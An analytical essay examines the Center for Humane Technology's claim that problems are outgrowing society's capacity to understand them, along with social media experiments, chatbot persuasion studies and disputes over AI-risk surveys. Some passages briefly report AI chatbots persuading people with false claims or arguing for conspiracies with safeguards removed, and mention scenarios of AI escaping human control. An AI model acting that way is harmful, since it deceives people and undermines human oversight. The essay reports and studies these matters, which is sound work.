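# The complexity gap: the Center for Humane Technology's claim that problems are outgrowing our capacity to govern them

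## What the complexity gap is and how the claim has changed

The complexity gap is the distance between how complex the world's problems are and how well people and institutions can understand and respond to them. The idea comes from the Center for Humane Technology (CHT), an American nonprofit that campaigns to change how companies design and release technology, and especially from its co-founder Tristan Harris. CHT usually calls it the "wisdom gap". Harris and his colleagues argue that technology is a major reason the gap is widening, and that AI is now widening it faster.

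Tristan Harris traces his interest in the subject to a childhood as a magician, and then to Stanford's Persuasive Technology Lab and a job as a design ethicist at Google. He hosts the podcast *Your Undivided Attention* with his co-founder Aza Raskin. Many people know CHT through *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary about social media that centres on Harris. Social media was CHT's main concern until January 2023. That month, Harris told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he and Raskin took calls from people inside AI laboratories warning of a coming jump in capabilities. The two interviewed about a hundred people, created a presentation called *The AI Dilemma*, and moved the whole organisation to AI. The idea of the complexity gap predates that move, and its meaning changed as CHT's focus did.

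The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) defines the complexity gap as the gap between the complexity of the world and "our ability to make sense ...". The definition appears in *What Is Humane Technology?*, a podcast episode of 7 April 2022 that introduced a free online course, *Foundations of Humane Technology*. CHT uses "sense-making" to mean how people, alone and together, work out what is true and what matters.

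CHT argues that technology widens the gap in two ways. It makes issues more complex, and CHT's example is synthetic media (fabricated pictures, sound and video), which makes the truth harder to find. It also weakens people's ability to make sense of issues, because persuasive products push them into narrower and more polarised stories about the world. Synthetic media is a better example of the second effect than the first. A fake video is not a very complex problem in itself; it harms people's ability to find out what happened, so listing it under both effects counts the same harm twice.

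CHT also gives a shorter definition on the same page, which compares the complexity of issues with society's ability to make sense of them but leaves out its ability to respond. A society can understand a problem well and still fail to act on it, and that failure counts as part of the gap only under the longer definition.

### Three versions, 2019 to 2023

Harris, in *Humane*, a 2019 talk to people from the technology industry, gave the earliest of three versions. The problems he named were climate change and inequality. These are "going up", and so is the need for people to agree with one another, but "our capacity to do that is going down because of human downgrading". Human downgrading was CHT's new name for the loss of attention, civility and shared truth that it blames on the attention economy, the business of capturing people's time on a service and selling it to advertisers. (In the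 transcript Harris has both the "ability and need" to agree going up, which contradicts his next sentence. He presumably meant the need.)

Complexity plays no part in this version. The problems get worse, and technology does not cause them. Technology's whole contribution is to the falling line, and that is where Harris put his evidence. He cited figures on the flat-earth theory, for instance: about 20 percent of Google's search results favoured it, against 35 percent of YouTube's search results and 90 percent of YouTube's recommendations. (YouTube had since turned those recommendations down, he added.)

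Another of Harris's examples counts against the claim of decline. When researchers asked Americans how much of the country's wealth the richest fifth ought to own, Democrats and Republicans gave much the same answer. Harris used this to argue that people agree on more than they think. If so, the capacity to agree may be intact, and the platforms may give people few occasions to use it. A fair test of the 2019 version would need measurements showing that attention, civility or agreement about facts had declined over time, not just failed to improve, and some reason to think the platforms caused the decline.

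Complexity became part of the claim during 2022. SXSW's *Humane Technology* (2022), the programme entry for Harris's session at the South by Southwest festival on 12 March, does not mention it. The entry describes a discussion of misinformation and what humane technology could do about it. The definition quoted above followed in April. *How Can Wisdom Protect Humanity From Technology?*, Unfinished's announcement of Harris's September talk at Unfinished Live in New York, places the wisdom gap between "the rising, interconnected complexity of our problems" and the ability to make sense of it all. Its examples are migration triggered by the climate crisis and the fragility of the world economy.

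The rising line now represents how hard problems are to understand, whereas in 2019 it represented how bad they were. A problem can become more dangerous without becoming more complex, and vice versa. The other line also changed, and the 2022 texts describe it inconsistently. In April, CHT wrote that technology was "eroding" people's ability to make sense of the world. In September, it wrote only that this ability was "not matching pace", which could be true even if the ability were improving.

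Testing the 2022 version requires a measure of complexity that does not depend on how confused people are. Otherwise the same confusion counts as proof both that issues are complex and that sense-making has failed, and the gap exists by definition.

Harris gave another version in an interview of 16 May 2023, *The Complexity of Technology’s Consequences Is Going Up Exponentially*, in Issues in Science and Technology. He describes the complexity of technology's consequences for society as "a line that's going up exponentially", while "our wisdom and awareness at institutions and in culture" fails to keep up. In this version, technology replaces climate change and inequality as the source of rising complexity. Harris's examples are AI systems with unexpected abilities, such as knowing chemistry or getting workers on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to do things in the physical world, and a Facebook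 language model that leaked onto the internet and now runs on a laptop, where regulators can't reach it.

In the interview, Harris still includes the 2019 mechanism, but as a less direct cause. He argues that social media has eroded trust in institutions, so they cannot respond even when they try. He cites the Biden administration's Disinformation Governance Board, which critics called a "Ministry of Truth" and which the administration soon disbanded.

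Evidence for the 2023 version would compare how fast a technology's effects spread with how long institutions take to notice them and change the rules. The word "exponentially" needs separate support, because it describes a specific pattern of growth and Harris gives no unit for measuring the complexity of consequences. Computing power and numbers of users can be measured, and both have at times grown exponentially, but neither measures that complexity.

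To show how much the versions differ, we can write the gap as *C* − *W*, where *C* is complexity and *W* is capacity, assuming both can be measured on the same scale.

- In 2019 *W* falls, so the gap widens even if *C* stands still.
- In the September 2022 wording both may rise, and the gap widens as long as *C* rises faster.
- In 2023 *C* grows exponentially, and then any *W* that grows in a straight line falls behind in the end, however steep the line.

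The 2023 version therefore requires the least evidence about capacity and the most about complexity. All of this assumes that complexity and capacity can be measured on a common scale, which CHT doesn't provide in any of these statements.

Harris kept using earlier versions of the claim as he took up new ones. On 24 May 2023, eight days after the interview, he returned to the 2022 version, about the world's problems at large, in a speech at the Nobel Prize Summit in Washington, this time adding AI as a multiplier. According to Rev's *Nobel Prize Summit 2023 Transcript* (2023), he listed pandemics, nuclear escalation, energy crises, debt and misinformation, and said that AI "steepens the curve" for all of them.

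In his TED talk *The Narrow Path*, Harris (2025) called the damage from social media "totally preventable" and blamed a lack of clarity about the downsides and a failure to face them honestly. This is hard to reconcile with the other versions of the claim. If people could have prevented the harm by being honest about it, the trouble was more that they had reasons not to look than that the problem had outgrown their understanding.

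### The name

CHT uses the term "wisdom gap." The term "complexity gap" is much less well sourced. *Making Sense of Misinformation* (2023), the National Academies' official proceedings of the Nobel Prize Summit, paraphrases Harris as contending that wisdom is the key to closing the complexity gap. The phrase does not occur in Rev's transcript of his speech, and no first-hand use of it by Harris or CHT is known, though it may have appeared on one of the slides he showed.

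The two names mean the same thing, but "complexity gap" emphasizes the growing complexity of problems, while "wisdom gap" emphasizes our limited capacity to govern them. "Wisdom" also suggests good judgement and restraint, which are harder to measure than knowledge and do not necessarily come with more information.

### Where the idea came from

Harris opens most of his presentations with a line from the Harvard biologist E. O. Wilson, who said humanity's real problem is its combination of "Paleolithic emotions, medieval institutions, and God-like technology". The National Academies trace the remark to a debate at the Harvard Museum of Natural History on 9 September 2009. Harris quoted it as "real problem" in 2019 and 2023, while CHT's 2022 podcast page has "fundamental problem". Wilson described a mismatch between minds, institutions and technology from different ages, which Harris's later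 argument builds on, but he didn't mention complexity or a widening gap. Harris added the idea that the gap is widening. In his 2019 talk he did so immediately after the quotation, contrasting ancient instincts with "exponential tech".

The other source is Daniel Schmachtenberger, a social philosopher and a friend of Harris. The two recorded a long conversation in about 2018, Civilization Emerging's *How Social Media and Ai Hijack Your Brain*. In it Harris says the worst effect of social media is fractured sense-making, worse than addiction or lost time, and that he learned a lot of this from talking with Schmachtenberger. Schmachtenberger then asks what follows when sense-making declines while "choice making is going up". By choice making he means the power of choices. Technology increases the effect of each decision while degrading the information people need to decide well.

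This looks like an early form of the wisdom gap, in which power is what grows. Harris still brings up power in later versions. In the 2023 interview he says that power must be matched by responsibility, awareness and wisdom, then moves on to complexity as if it were the same subject. But something can be powerful without being complex, or complex without giving anyone much power. A hydrogen bomb is enormously powerful, and its danger is easy to understand. The world's supply chains are very complex, but nobody has much power over them. Evidence that technology gives more people more power, which is plentiful for AI, does not by itself show that problems are becoming harder to understand.

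### Older ideas that resemble it

Thomas Homer-Dixon, a Canadian political scientist, made the nearest earlier argument in *The Ingenuity Gap* (2000). He compared how much ingenuity a society needs with how much it can supply, defining ingenuity as practical ideas for solving technical and social problems. The need rises as the world grows more crowded, more connected and faster. The supply can fall short because the science is hard, or because interest groups block reforms that everyone knows how to make. CHT's 2022 version is close to this but adds the attention economy, an industry that CHT says lowers the supply as a side effect of how it earns its money.

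The American sociologist William Ogburn introduced the much older term "cultural lag" in *Social Change* (1922). It refers to the period when one part of a culture, usually its technology, has changed but the customs and laws that depend on it have not yet adjusted. In one of his examples, machines injured American workers for decades before the states passed compensation laws. That lag ended, but CHT makes the stronger claim that the gap is growing and that technology damages the means of closing it.

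Lawyers use a narrower term, the "pacing problem", for law and regulation falling behind innovation. Gary Marchant and other scholars of technology law set it out in a 2011 book. Harris's 2023 version of the complexity gap is close to it, but the pacing problem involves no claim about what the public understands. Regulation can also be slow for reasons other than complexity, such as a crowded legislative calendar or lobbying to keep the old rules. A list of late statutes is therefore hardly any evidence that sense-making has declined, even though it is good evidence for the pacing problem.

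### The argument in five steps

Harris makes his case in pieces, over several years and to different audiences. In order, it runs as follows.

1. **The problems facing humanity are growing more complex.** This is the 2022 claim. The 2023 interview narrows it to the consequences of technology.
2. **Technology holds back or lowers people's capacity to understand those problems.** "Lowers" is the 2019 claim and needs proof of a decline. "Holds back" needs only proof that people would understand more without the technology, or with a better design of it.
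3. **Institutions adapt more slowly than technology changes.** Harris compares two "update loops". In one, institutions notice a change, decide on a response and revise their rules. In the other, companies improve their products. Step 3 can hold even if step 2 is false.
4. **Risk grows in the difference.** Harris says that fragility grows there too, along with externalities, the costs of an activity that fall on people other than those who profit from it. With AI he adds existential risk. The step assumes that the consequences institutions fail to foresee are often harmful, and that they do the harm before anyone can correct it.
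5. **So technology must slow down or governance must speed up.** Harris puts the choice in nearly these words in the 2023 interview. His remedy of 2019, to redesign products so that people find it easier to understand one another and agree, fits neither half comfortably.

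## Whether problems are outgrowing our ability to understand them

The Center for Humane Technology gives no unit for either of its two lines, complexity and capacity, so nobody can say how wide the gap is or whether it is widening.

Whether problems are outgrowing our ability to understand them depends heavily on how we measure complexity. Suppose a country goes from 10 pressing issues to 20 while its government doubles its staff of policy analysts. If we count issues, complexity has doubled and capacity has kept up. But issues can affect one another, and *n* issues form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 issues have 45 possible pairs and 20 issues have 190. If we count pairs, complexity has more than quadrupled and capacity has fallen far behind.

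### Possible links and actual links

Counting the pairs of issues also gives the best simple argument for step 1, that problems are growing more complex. If any issue may affect any other, the work of understanding them grows roughly with the square of the number of issues, and few governments can expand their staff that fast. Some of these links are certainly real. For example, Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 raised the price of natural gas, a raw material for nitrogen fertiliser, which increased the cost of growing food in countries far from the war.

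The figure of 190 counts every possible link among 20 issues, but most pairs of issues hardly interact. If each issue is linked to about four others, 10 issues have about 20 links and 20 issues have about 40, so doubling the issues only doubles the complexity. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist, argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that the parts of complex systems tend to have strong links inside them and weak links between them, so people can study each part almost on its own. If 20 issues fall into four groups of five, there are 40 pairs of issues within the groups and 6 pairs of groups, which makes 46 relationships to watch instead of 190. The argument from interconnection therefore needs evidence that the number of actual links is growing faster than the number of issues.

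### A measurement: the growth of law

Law is one of the few fields where researchers can count such links. *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (Katz, Coupette and colleagues, 2020) compared the federal statutes of the United States and Germany in 1994 and 2018.

| | United States | Germany |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words | 14.0 to 21.2 million (+51%) | 4.5 to 7.4 million (+64%) |
| Structural elements (chapters, sections and so on) | 452,400 to 828,100 (+83%) | 120,600 to 161,400 (+34%) |
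| Cross-references | 58,000 to 88,600 (+53%) | 76,900 to 139,100 (+81%) |

The growth is large for legal systems that were already mature in 1994, but it is slow. The word count grew by about 1.7 percent a year in American law and 2.1 percent in German law.

The figures also allow a rough test of the argument from pairs. American law has 1.83 times as many elements as in 1994, so if cross-references grew in proportion to the number of possible pairs, it would have about 3.3 times as many cross-references. It has about 1.5 times as many. The argument does fit Germany, where the same calculation predicts 1.8 times as many and the actual figure is 1.8. Katz and colleagues suggest that drafters use subdivisions and cross-references as substitutes. If so, some of the difference reflects drafting style.

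The count leaves out court decisions and agency regulations. This matters most for the United States, where regulations increasingly dominate the legal system, according to *Measuring Law Over Time* (2021), a follow-up that included them.

A bigger difficulty is that the growth of law could belong to either of CHT's two lines. Statutes on social welfare and financial regulation grew fastest in both countries. A long statute on bank risk is evidence that banking has become complicated, but also that a legislature understood the problem well enough to write rules for it. Word counts therefore can't show whether the gap between the lines has widened. The growth does show that the rules have become harder to use. Katz and colleagues point out that anyone trying to understand one rule must more often piece it together from several places.

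### Making the claim exact

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and early theorist of control systems, offered a way to measure the complexity of problems and our capacity to govern them on the same scale. His law of requisite variety, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), holds that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the different disturbances it faces. Ashby used "variety" to mean the number of different states something can be in. CHT's case does not rest on his work, but the law puts its claim in a testable form.

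Suppose a power plant can develop any of 12 faults, its operator has 3 possible responses, and under any one response, different faults lead to different outcomes. Each outcome can then result from at most one fault per response, or at most 3 faults in total. The 12 faults therefore lead to at least 12/3 = 4 outcomes. If only one outcome is safe, at least 9 of the 12 faults end badly, however skilful the operator is.

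In logarithms the division becomes a subtraction:

log₂(outcomes) ≥ log₂(disturbances) − log₂(responses)

The right-hand side is the gap *C* − *W* measured in bits. For the power plant, it is 3.58 − 1.58 = 2 bits. The gap stays the same if faults and responses both double, and it widens only if faults multiply by a larger factor than responses.

The minimum depends on the assumption about different outcomes. If each response gives the same outcome for two faults, it falls from 4 outcomes to 2. Many good policies work this way. Rules that make banks hold more capital protect them against losses from a property crash, a fraud or a pandemic, and the regulator doesn't have to foresee which. So a more varied set of threats does not always need an equally varied set of responses. Applying Ashby's law also requires counting the possible disturbances. An engineer can do this for the faults of a power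 plant, but nobody has a list of the disturbances facing humanity.

### Complexity as the solution

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the American anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, adding officials, specialists and rules. Each addition takes resources. The early ones bring large benefits because people tend to try the easiest and most effective measures first, while later ones bring less for the same resources. Eventually a society uses so much to maintain itself that it has little in reserve for the next crisis. Tainter argued that this happened to the western Roman Empire, which paid for a larger army and bureaucracy with heavier taxes and debased coins.

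If Tainter is right, step 1 can be true even if technology does nothing to people's minds. The growth of law fits this account, though word counts measure only the cost of complexity and not what it returns. Better evidence comes from research. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Yet the doublings kept coming at about the same pace. Falling returns per researcher did not mean failure, because the industry could afford to hire more of them. (The figures also predate AI that does research, which may change the sum.)

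The usual reply to Tainter, and to CHT, is that a society can handle problems that no single member fully understands. Scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first vaccines that December. Nobody involved understood every part of the work, which included virology, trial statistics and cold storage. Specialisation gives a society more ways to respond to problems, and a test of what the average citizen knows will miss most of them.

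But specialists are only useful if other people can tell whom to believe. Millions of people refused the vaccines even though they worked. This is the strongest support for step 2, because CHT's complaint about the attention economy is more about trust and shared facts than expertise.

### What experiments on social media found

The largest tests took place around the 2020 US presidential election, when academics worked with Meta to change what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram. The academics had the final say over the analysis and took no money from Meta. Michael Wagner, the professor who observed the project from outside, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

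Three of the experiments appeared in July 2023. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, one gave more than 20,000 Facebook users and about as many Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one. They spent far less time on both platforms. On Facebook they saw almost half as much uncivil content, while the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Neither polarisation nor political knowledge changed measurably. Another experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. Iyer reports that this also had no effect on polarisation, and that there was some sign that users knew less about the news.

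*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of "echo chambers" in a study of 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, the researchers cut the share of posts from politically like-minded sources from 53.7 to 36.2 percent. This had no measurable effect on any of eight measures of attitude, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, where one standard deviation is the typical spread between people. One likely reason is that political content made up only about 7 percent of what the median user saw.

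In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues went further and paid 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users to stay off those platforms. About a quarter received $150 to stay off for the six weeks before the election, and the rest received $25 to stay off for one week. This had almost no effect on polarisation. People who left Facebook seemed to know less about general news, and possibly believed less online misinformation. A similar experiment during the 2022 French presidential election fits the finding on news, as its title, *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, indicates. If capacity includes knowing what is going on, Facebook may raise it a little.

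*The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Li, Bond and colleagues, 2026) measured people's ability to tell true claims from false ones, which is different from knowing the news. The study tracked the devices of 624 Americans during the 2020 election and 1,010 during the pandemic, and repeatedly asked them to judge claims spreading online. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, people averaged about 0.75, and their tracked time on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram made no detectable difference. The study was not an experiment, and time spent is a crude measure, since an hour of cooking videos counts the same as an hour of conspiracy theories.

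Experiments on X (formerly Twitter) did find effects. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, wrote a browser extension that used a language model to spot posts expressing partisan hostility or contempt for democracy. It then moved such posts down, or added more of them, for a week. Among the 1,256 people who finished the study, those who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. (*Science* published the study in 2025, with changes of about two points each way, as Northeastern University reports.)

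Piccardi and colleagues equate these changes with about three years of the rise in American partisan hostility, which makes the effect sound larger than it is. The comparison is about size and does not show that feeds caused the rise. The final survey was the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows whether the change lasted.

X's own algorithm gave a different result. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023 that assigned 4,965 users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Hostility between the parties did not change. But people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right on policy and current events, while switching the algorithm off did not move people back. The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm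 led users to follow conservative activists, and that users kept following them after leaving the algorithmic feed.

This weakens the null results from Facebook, where researchers had only switched the algorithm off for people who had already used it for years. It is weaker support for CHT, because a move to the right or left isn't a loss of understanding. X's algorithm also demoted posts by traditional news media, which bears more on sense-making.

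### Why these experiments cannot settle the matter

CHT's claim is about whole societies over a decade or more, and an experiment that changes one person's feed for a few weeks leaves most of that out. Suppose a person's hostility depends on their own use of social media and on everyone else's:

hostility = *a* × own use + *b* × average use

Taking one person off Facebook changes their own use but not the average, so the experiment measures *a* but not *b*. Much of what worries CHT falls under *b*, including politicians who write for the algorithm, newspapers that chase clicks, and relatives who pass on what they read. A person who quits still lives among people who use Facebook. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this limit in discussing "general equilibrium" effects.

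Small effects could also build up. Nyhan and colleagues could detect a change in hostility as small as 0.019 standard deviations over three months. They would have missed an effect half that size, which would reach about 0.4 standard deviations, a large effect, if it accumulated steadily for ten years. Whether it would accumulate is unknown, since the effects of persuasion often fade. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the X study's researchers works, also notes that party loyalties may take much longer to shift than the several weeks an experiment lasts.

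Two further problems apply only to the Meta studies. During the 2020 experiments Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed, so the researchers compared their versions with an algorithm that kept changing. Meta's count of untrustworthy sources also includes only those its fact-checkers caught. *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, makes this criticism of a newer study, in which a source counted as untrustworthy only if it was caught twice. It adds that the fact-checkers published only about 300 American checks in January 2020.

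None of this is evidence that CHT is right. Testing a claim about societies requires comparing them, and the existing comparisons give mixed results. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2022) followed twelve rich countries over four decades. Hostility between parties rose most in the United States and fell in six of the twelve, although social media reached them all. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) found that the spread of fast mobile internet across 116 countries lowered approval of governments. This resembles the erosion of trust Harris describes, but approval fell partly because people learned about real corruption, so some of the trust they lost had been misplaced.

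The 2019 version of step 2, that the platforms caused an actual decline, is therefore unproven. Piccardi and colleagues' experiment gives some support to the weaker version, that a better design would leave people better able to deal with one another, though the effect was two degrees on a 100-degree scale.

### Chatbots

A chatbot can respond to a particular person's reasons, while a feed chooses among posts that other people wrote. Experiments have found larger effects from chatbots than from feeds, in both directions.

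Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that persuaded them. Each then had a short written conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to argue them out of it. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the drop persisted two months later. A fact-checker who examined 128 of the model's claims rated 127 true and one misleading. It seems more likely that few believers had ever met anyone with the patience and the facts to answer them than that such beliefs are nearly immune to evidence, as many psychologists had thought.

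The same ability can be used for other ends. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims, but the training and instructions that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots also moved voters towards the candidate they argued for during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland, and that those arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims.

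In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief about as well as it lowered it, and the ordinary version did nearly the same. These results count against the idea that truth has a built-in advantage in such conversations. But when the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracies.

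The volunteers in these studies talked to a chatbot because a researcher asked them to, and the models are old, so newer ones may well persuade better. Changing someone's mind about one theory also doesn't show that they understand the world better in general. For AI, then, step 2 depends heavily on what companies and their customers tell the models to do. An instruction to stick to the facts is easy to write, but a campaign seeking votes has a reason to leave it out.

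## The AI Dilemma and the dispute over its evidence

Harris and Raskin gave *The AI Dilemma* several times in early 2023, to invited audiences in New York, Washington and San Francisco. The best-known version is from 9 March, five days before OpenAI released GPT-4. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak introduced the talk, which had more than 1.6 million YouTube views by 11 May. The Center for Humane Technology's later account of the talk, also titled *The AI Dilemma*, lists "exponential capability growth outpacing our ability to steer it" among the organization's worries. This is the 2023 version of the complexity gap, applied to AI. Harris has been criticized most for the talk's claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction.

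### The argument of the talk

Harris and Raskin began with three rules of technology, according to The Singju Post's transcript. The rules are that a new technology creates a new class of responsibility, that it starts a race if it confers power, and that the race ends in tragedy if the competitors don't coordinate. Raskin illustrated the first rule with privacy, saying that Americans had no legal right to it until mass-produced cameras came onto the market and the lawyer Louis Brandeis had to invent one.

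The other two rules describe a race dynamic, in which each competitor moves faster than it thinks safe because it expects the others to do the same. Suppose two companies each decide whether to spend six months testing a new model. If both test, each earns 10. If both rush, each earns 7. If only one rushes, it earns 14 and the other earns 2. Rushing pays better whatever the other company does (14 against 10, or 7 against 2), so both rush. Both would earn more if they agreed to test, but neither can bring that about alone.

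Makers of digital cameras raced each other through the 2000s, and the main result was better and cheaper cameras rather than a tragedy. The third rule holds only when a race also harms people outside it, and Harris and Raskin turned to social media for evidence of such harm.

Harris called social media humanity's "first contact" with AI. The systems that choose posts and videos are a simple kind of AI, and their engineers only wanted to maximise engagement. He said this was enough to cause addiction, polarisation, fake news and the "breakdown of democracy". The "second contact" is with generative AI, which produces text, pictures, voices and code. Harris and Raskin predicted that it would bring automated hacking, blackmail and scams, and a "race to intimacy" between companies whose chatbots compete to be people's closest companion. Raskin had tried Snapchat's new chatbot while posing as a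 13-year-old being groomed by an adult, and it gave him friendly encouragement.

Harris said that social media had become so "entangled" with society that it was now hard to regulate. Once children's social lives, journalism, elections and part of the economy depend on a technology, a government can't restrict it without disrupting all of them. He and Raskin wanted action on generative AI before it reached that point, and they thought there was little time. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, compared with four and a half years for Facebook.

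Entanglement is the talk's main support for step 4, the claim that risk grows in the gap between complexity and capacity. Slow institutions do limited damage if they can still correct a mistake when they notice it, but they may be unable to if everyone depends on the technology by then. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He also argued that while a technology is still easy to control, nobody knows enough about its harms to choose the right controls. Harris and Raskin's answer was to make companies prove that their models are safe, as makers of drugs and aircraft must, and to slow the public release of models but not the research.

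Entanglement seems to delay regulation more than prevent it. In December 2025, Australia barred children under 16 from holding accounts on the main social media platforms, about nineteen years after Facebook opened to the general public.

The speakers set aside the scenario in which an AI improves itself, escapes human control and kills everyone. Raskin called it "a significant and real concern" but said it wasn't what they had come to talk about. Step 4 therefore doesn't need a rogue AI, at least in this talk. Yet the extinction statistic, which Harris gave near the start and repeated later, is about losing control of AI. Even if it were perfectly accurate, it would do little for the argument about races and entanglement. (Harris has since brought the scenario into his case. Speaking to The Great Simplification in March 2026, he listed loss of control among the main risks.)

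### Half of AI researchers

Harris told the audience that half of all AI researchers put the risk of human extinction through loss of control over AI at 10 percent or more. He compared this to boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it say it has a 10 percent chance of crashing.

The figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at either of two large machine-learning conferences in 2021, and 738 of them (17 percent) responded. One question was how likely it is that human inability to control future AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 162 answers was 10 percent.

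In her Techdirt article *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes about technology panics, attacked Harris's use of the survey. She cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who had pointed out that only 81 people put the probability at 10 percent or higher. The objection is fair, because hundreds of thousands of people do AI research and Harris presented the views of 81 as those of half the profession.

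The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023) makes a weaker objection, that only 20 percent of respondents "answered the question at all". Most respondents never saw the question, because AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of questions to keep the survey short. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, reports that in the 2023 round an average of 96 percent of the people who saw a question answered it.

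A random sample of 162 is large enough for a rough estimate. If half of them give a certain answer, the true share in the group they come from is probably between 42 and 58 percent. The people who never replied are a much bigger problem. If half of the 17 percent who replied hold this view, the share among all the researchers contacted could be anywhere from about 9 percent, if nobody else agreed, to 91 percent, if everyone else did. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone can't rule them out.

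Grace has some evidence that the people who didn't answer the survey were not so different from those who did. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. The best evidence is that respondents who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk of 5 percent, the same as the whole group. Such people had little reason to seek out a survey about AI risk. But this evidence supports a median of 5 percent, and Harris's claim was about a risk of 10 percent.

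Harris's wording added to the problem by leaving out "disempowerment", which could cover futures in which everyone survives. Grace acknowledges that some respondents seem to have been thinking of catastrophes other than extinction, which can make "risk of extinction" a misleading summary. Harris also quoted the question with the higher median. Another 149 people answered a broader version, about AI causing extinction or disempowerment in any way, and their median was 5 percent. A broad risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, and Grace called the result weird in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). She guessed that it arose because different people answered the two questions.

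AI Impacts also asked all respondents how likely it was that advanced AI would turn out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" in the long run. Of these, 48 percent put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 25 percent put it at zero. According to *Video Link*, a forum post about the interview, Raskin used this safer figure on NBC, where he referred to nearly half of researchers and an extremely bad outcome "like human extinction". He still went on to tell the story about the plane.

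No survey could fix the flaw in that comparison. Aircraft engineers have test flights and crash records for an existing machine, while the researchers were guessing about machines nobody had built, and their guesses covered no fixed period.

### The larger survey

AI Impacts ran a bigger survey in October 2023. It wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six venues, and 2,778 replied. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues released the results in January 2024 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The table gives the share of respondents who put each risk at 10 percent or more.

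| Question | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long-run effect of advanced AI is "extremely bad" | 48% of 559 | 38% of 2,704 |
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | median 5%, 149 answers | 47% of 1,321 |
| The same, within 100 years | not asked | 41% of 655 |
| The same, through failure to control AI | 50% of 162 | 51% of 661 |

The last row is Harris's claim, and it held up with four times as many answers, so critics can no longer dismiss the number on the grounds that it came from only 162 people. But only one of the four wordings produced "half", and the lowest result was 38 percent. The narrower question about control again drew a higher share than the broader one, which suggests that many people were giving a rough impression of danger rather than a calculated estimate.

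Other groups give much lower numbers. In a study cited by Grace and colleagues, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) put it at 0.38 percent. Grace and colleagues' own respondents were also more hopeful than Harris's line suggests. Of these, 68 percent thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, and 55 percent thought people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

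Weiss-Blatt also complained that the survey had not yet appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and that AI Impacts gets its money from organisations worried about AI risk. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* has since published both rounds, in October 2025. On the funding, Grace replies that such money is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of it goes to paying respondents to raise participation. The funding is a good reason to check the survey. The 2022 data are public, and Weiss-Blatt did check them, but her objections are about who answered and what the questions meant, not about errors in the arithmetic.

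Newer evidence measures other things. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35 percent wanted slower progress and 39 percent wanted faster. Opinion may have shifted, but the two surveys asked different questions.

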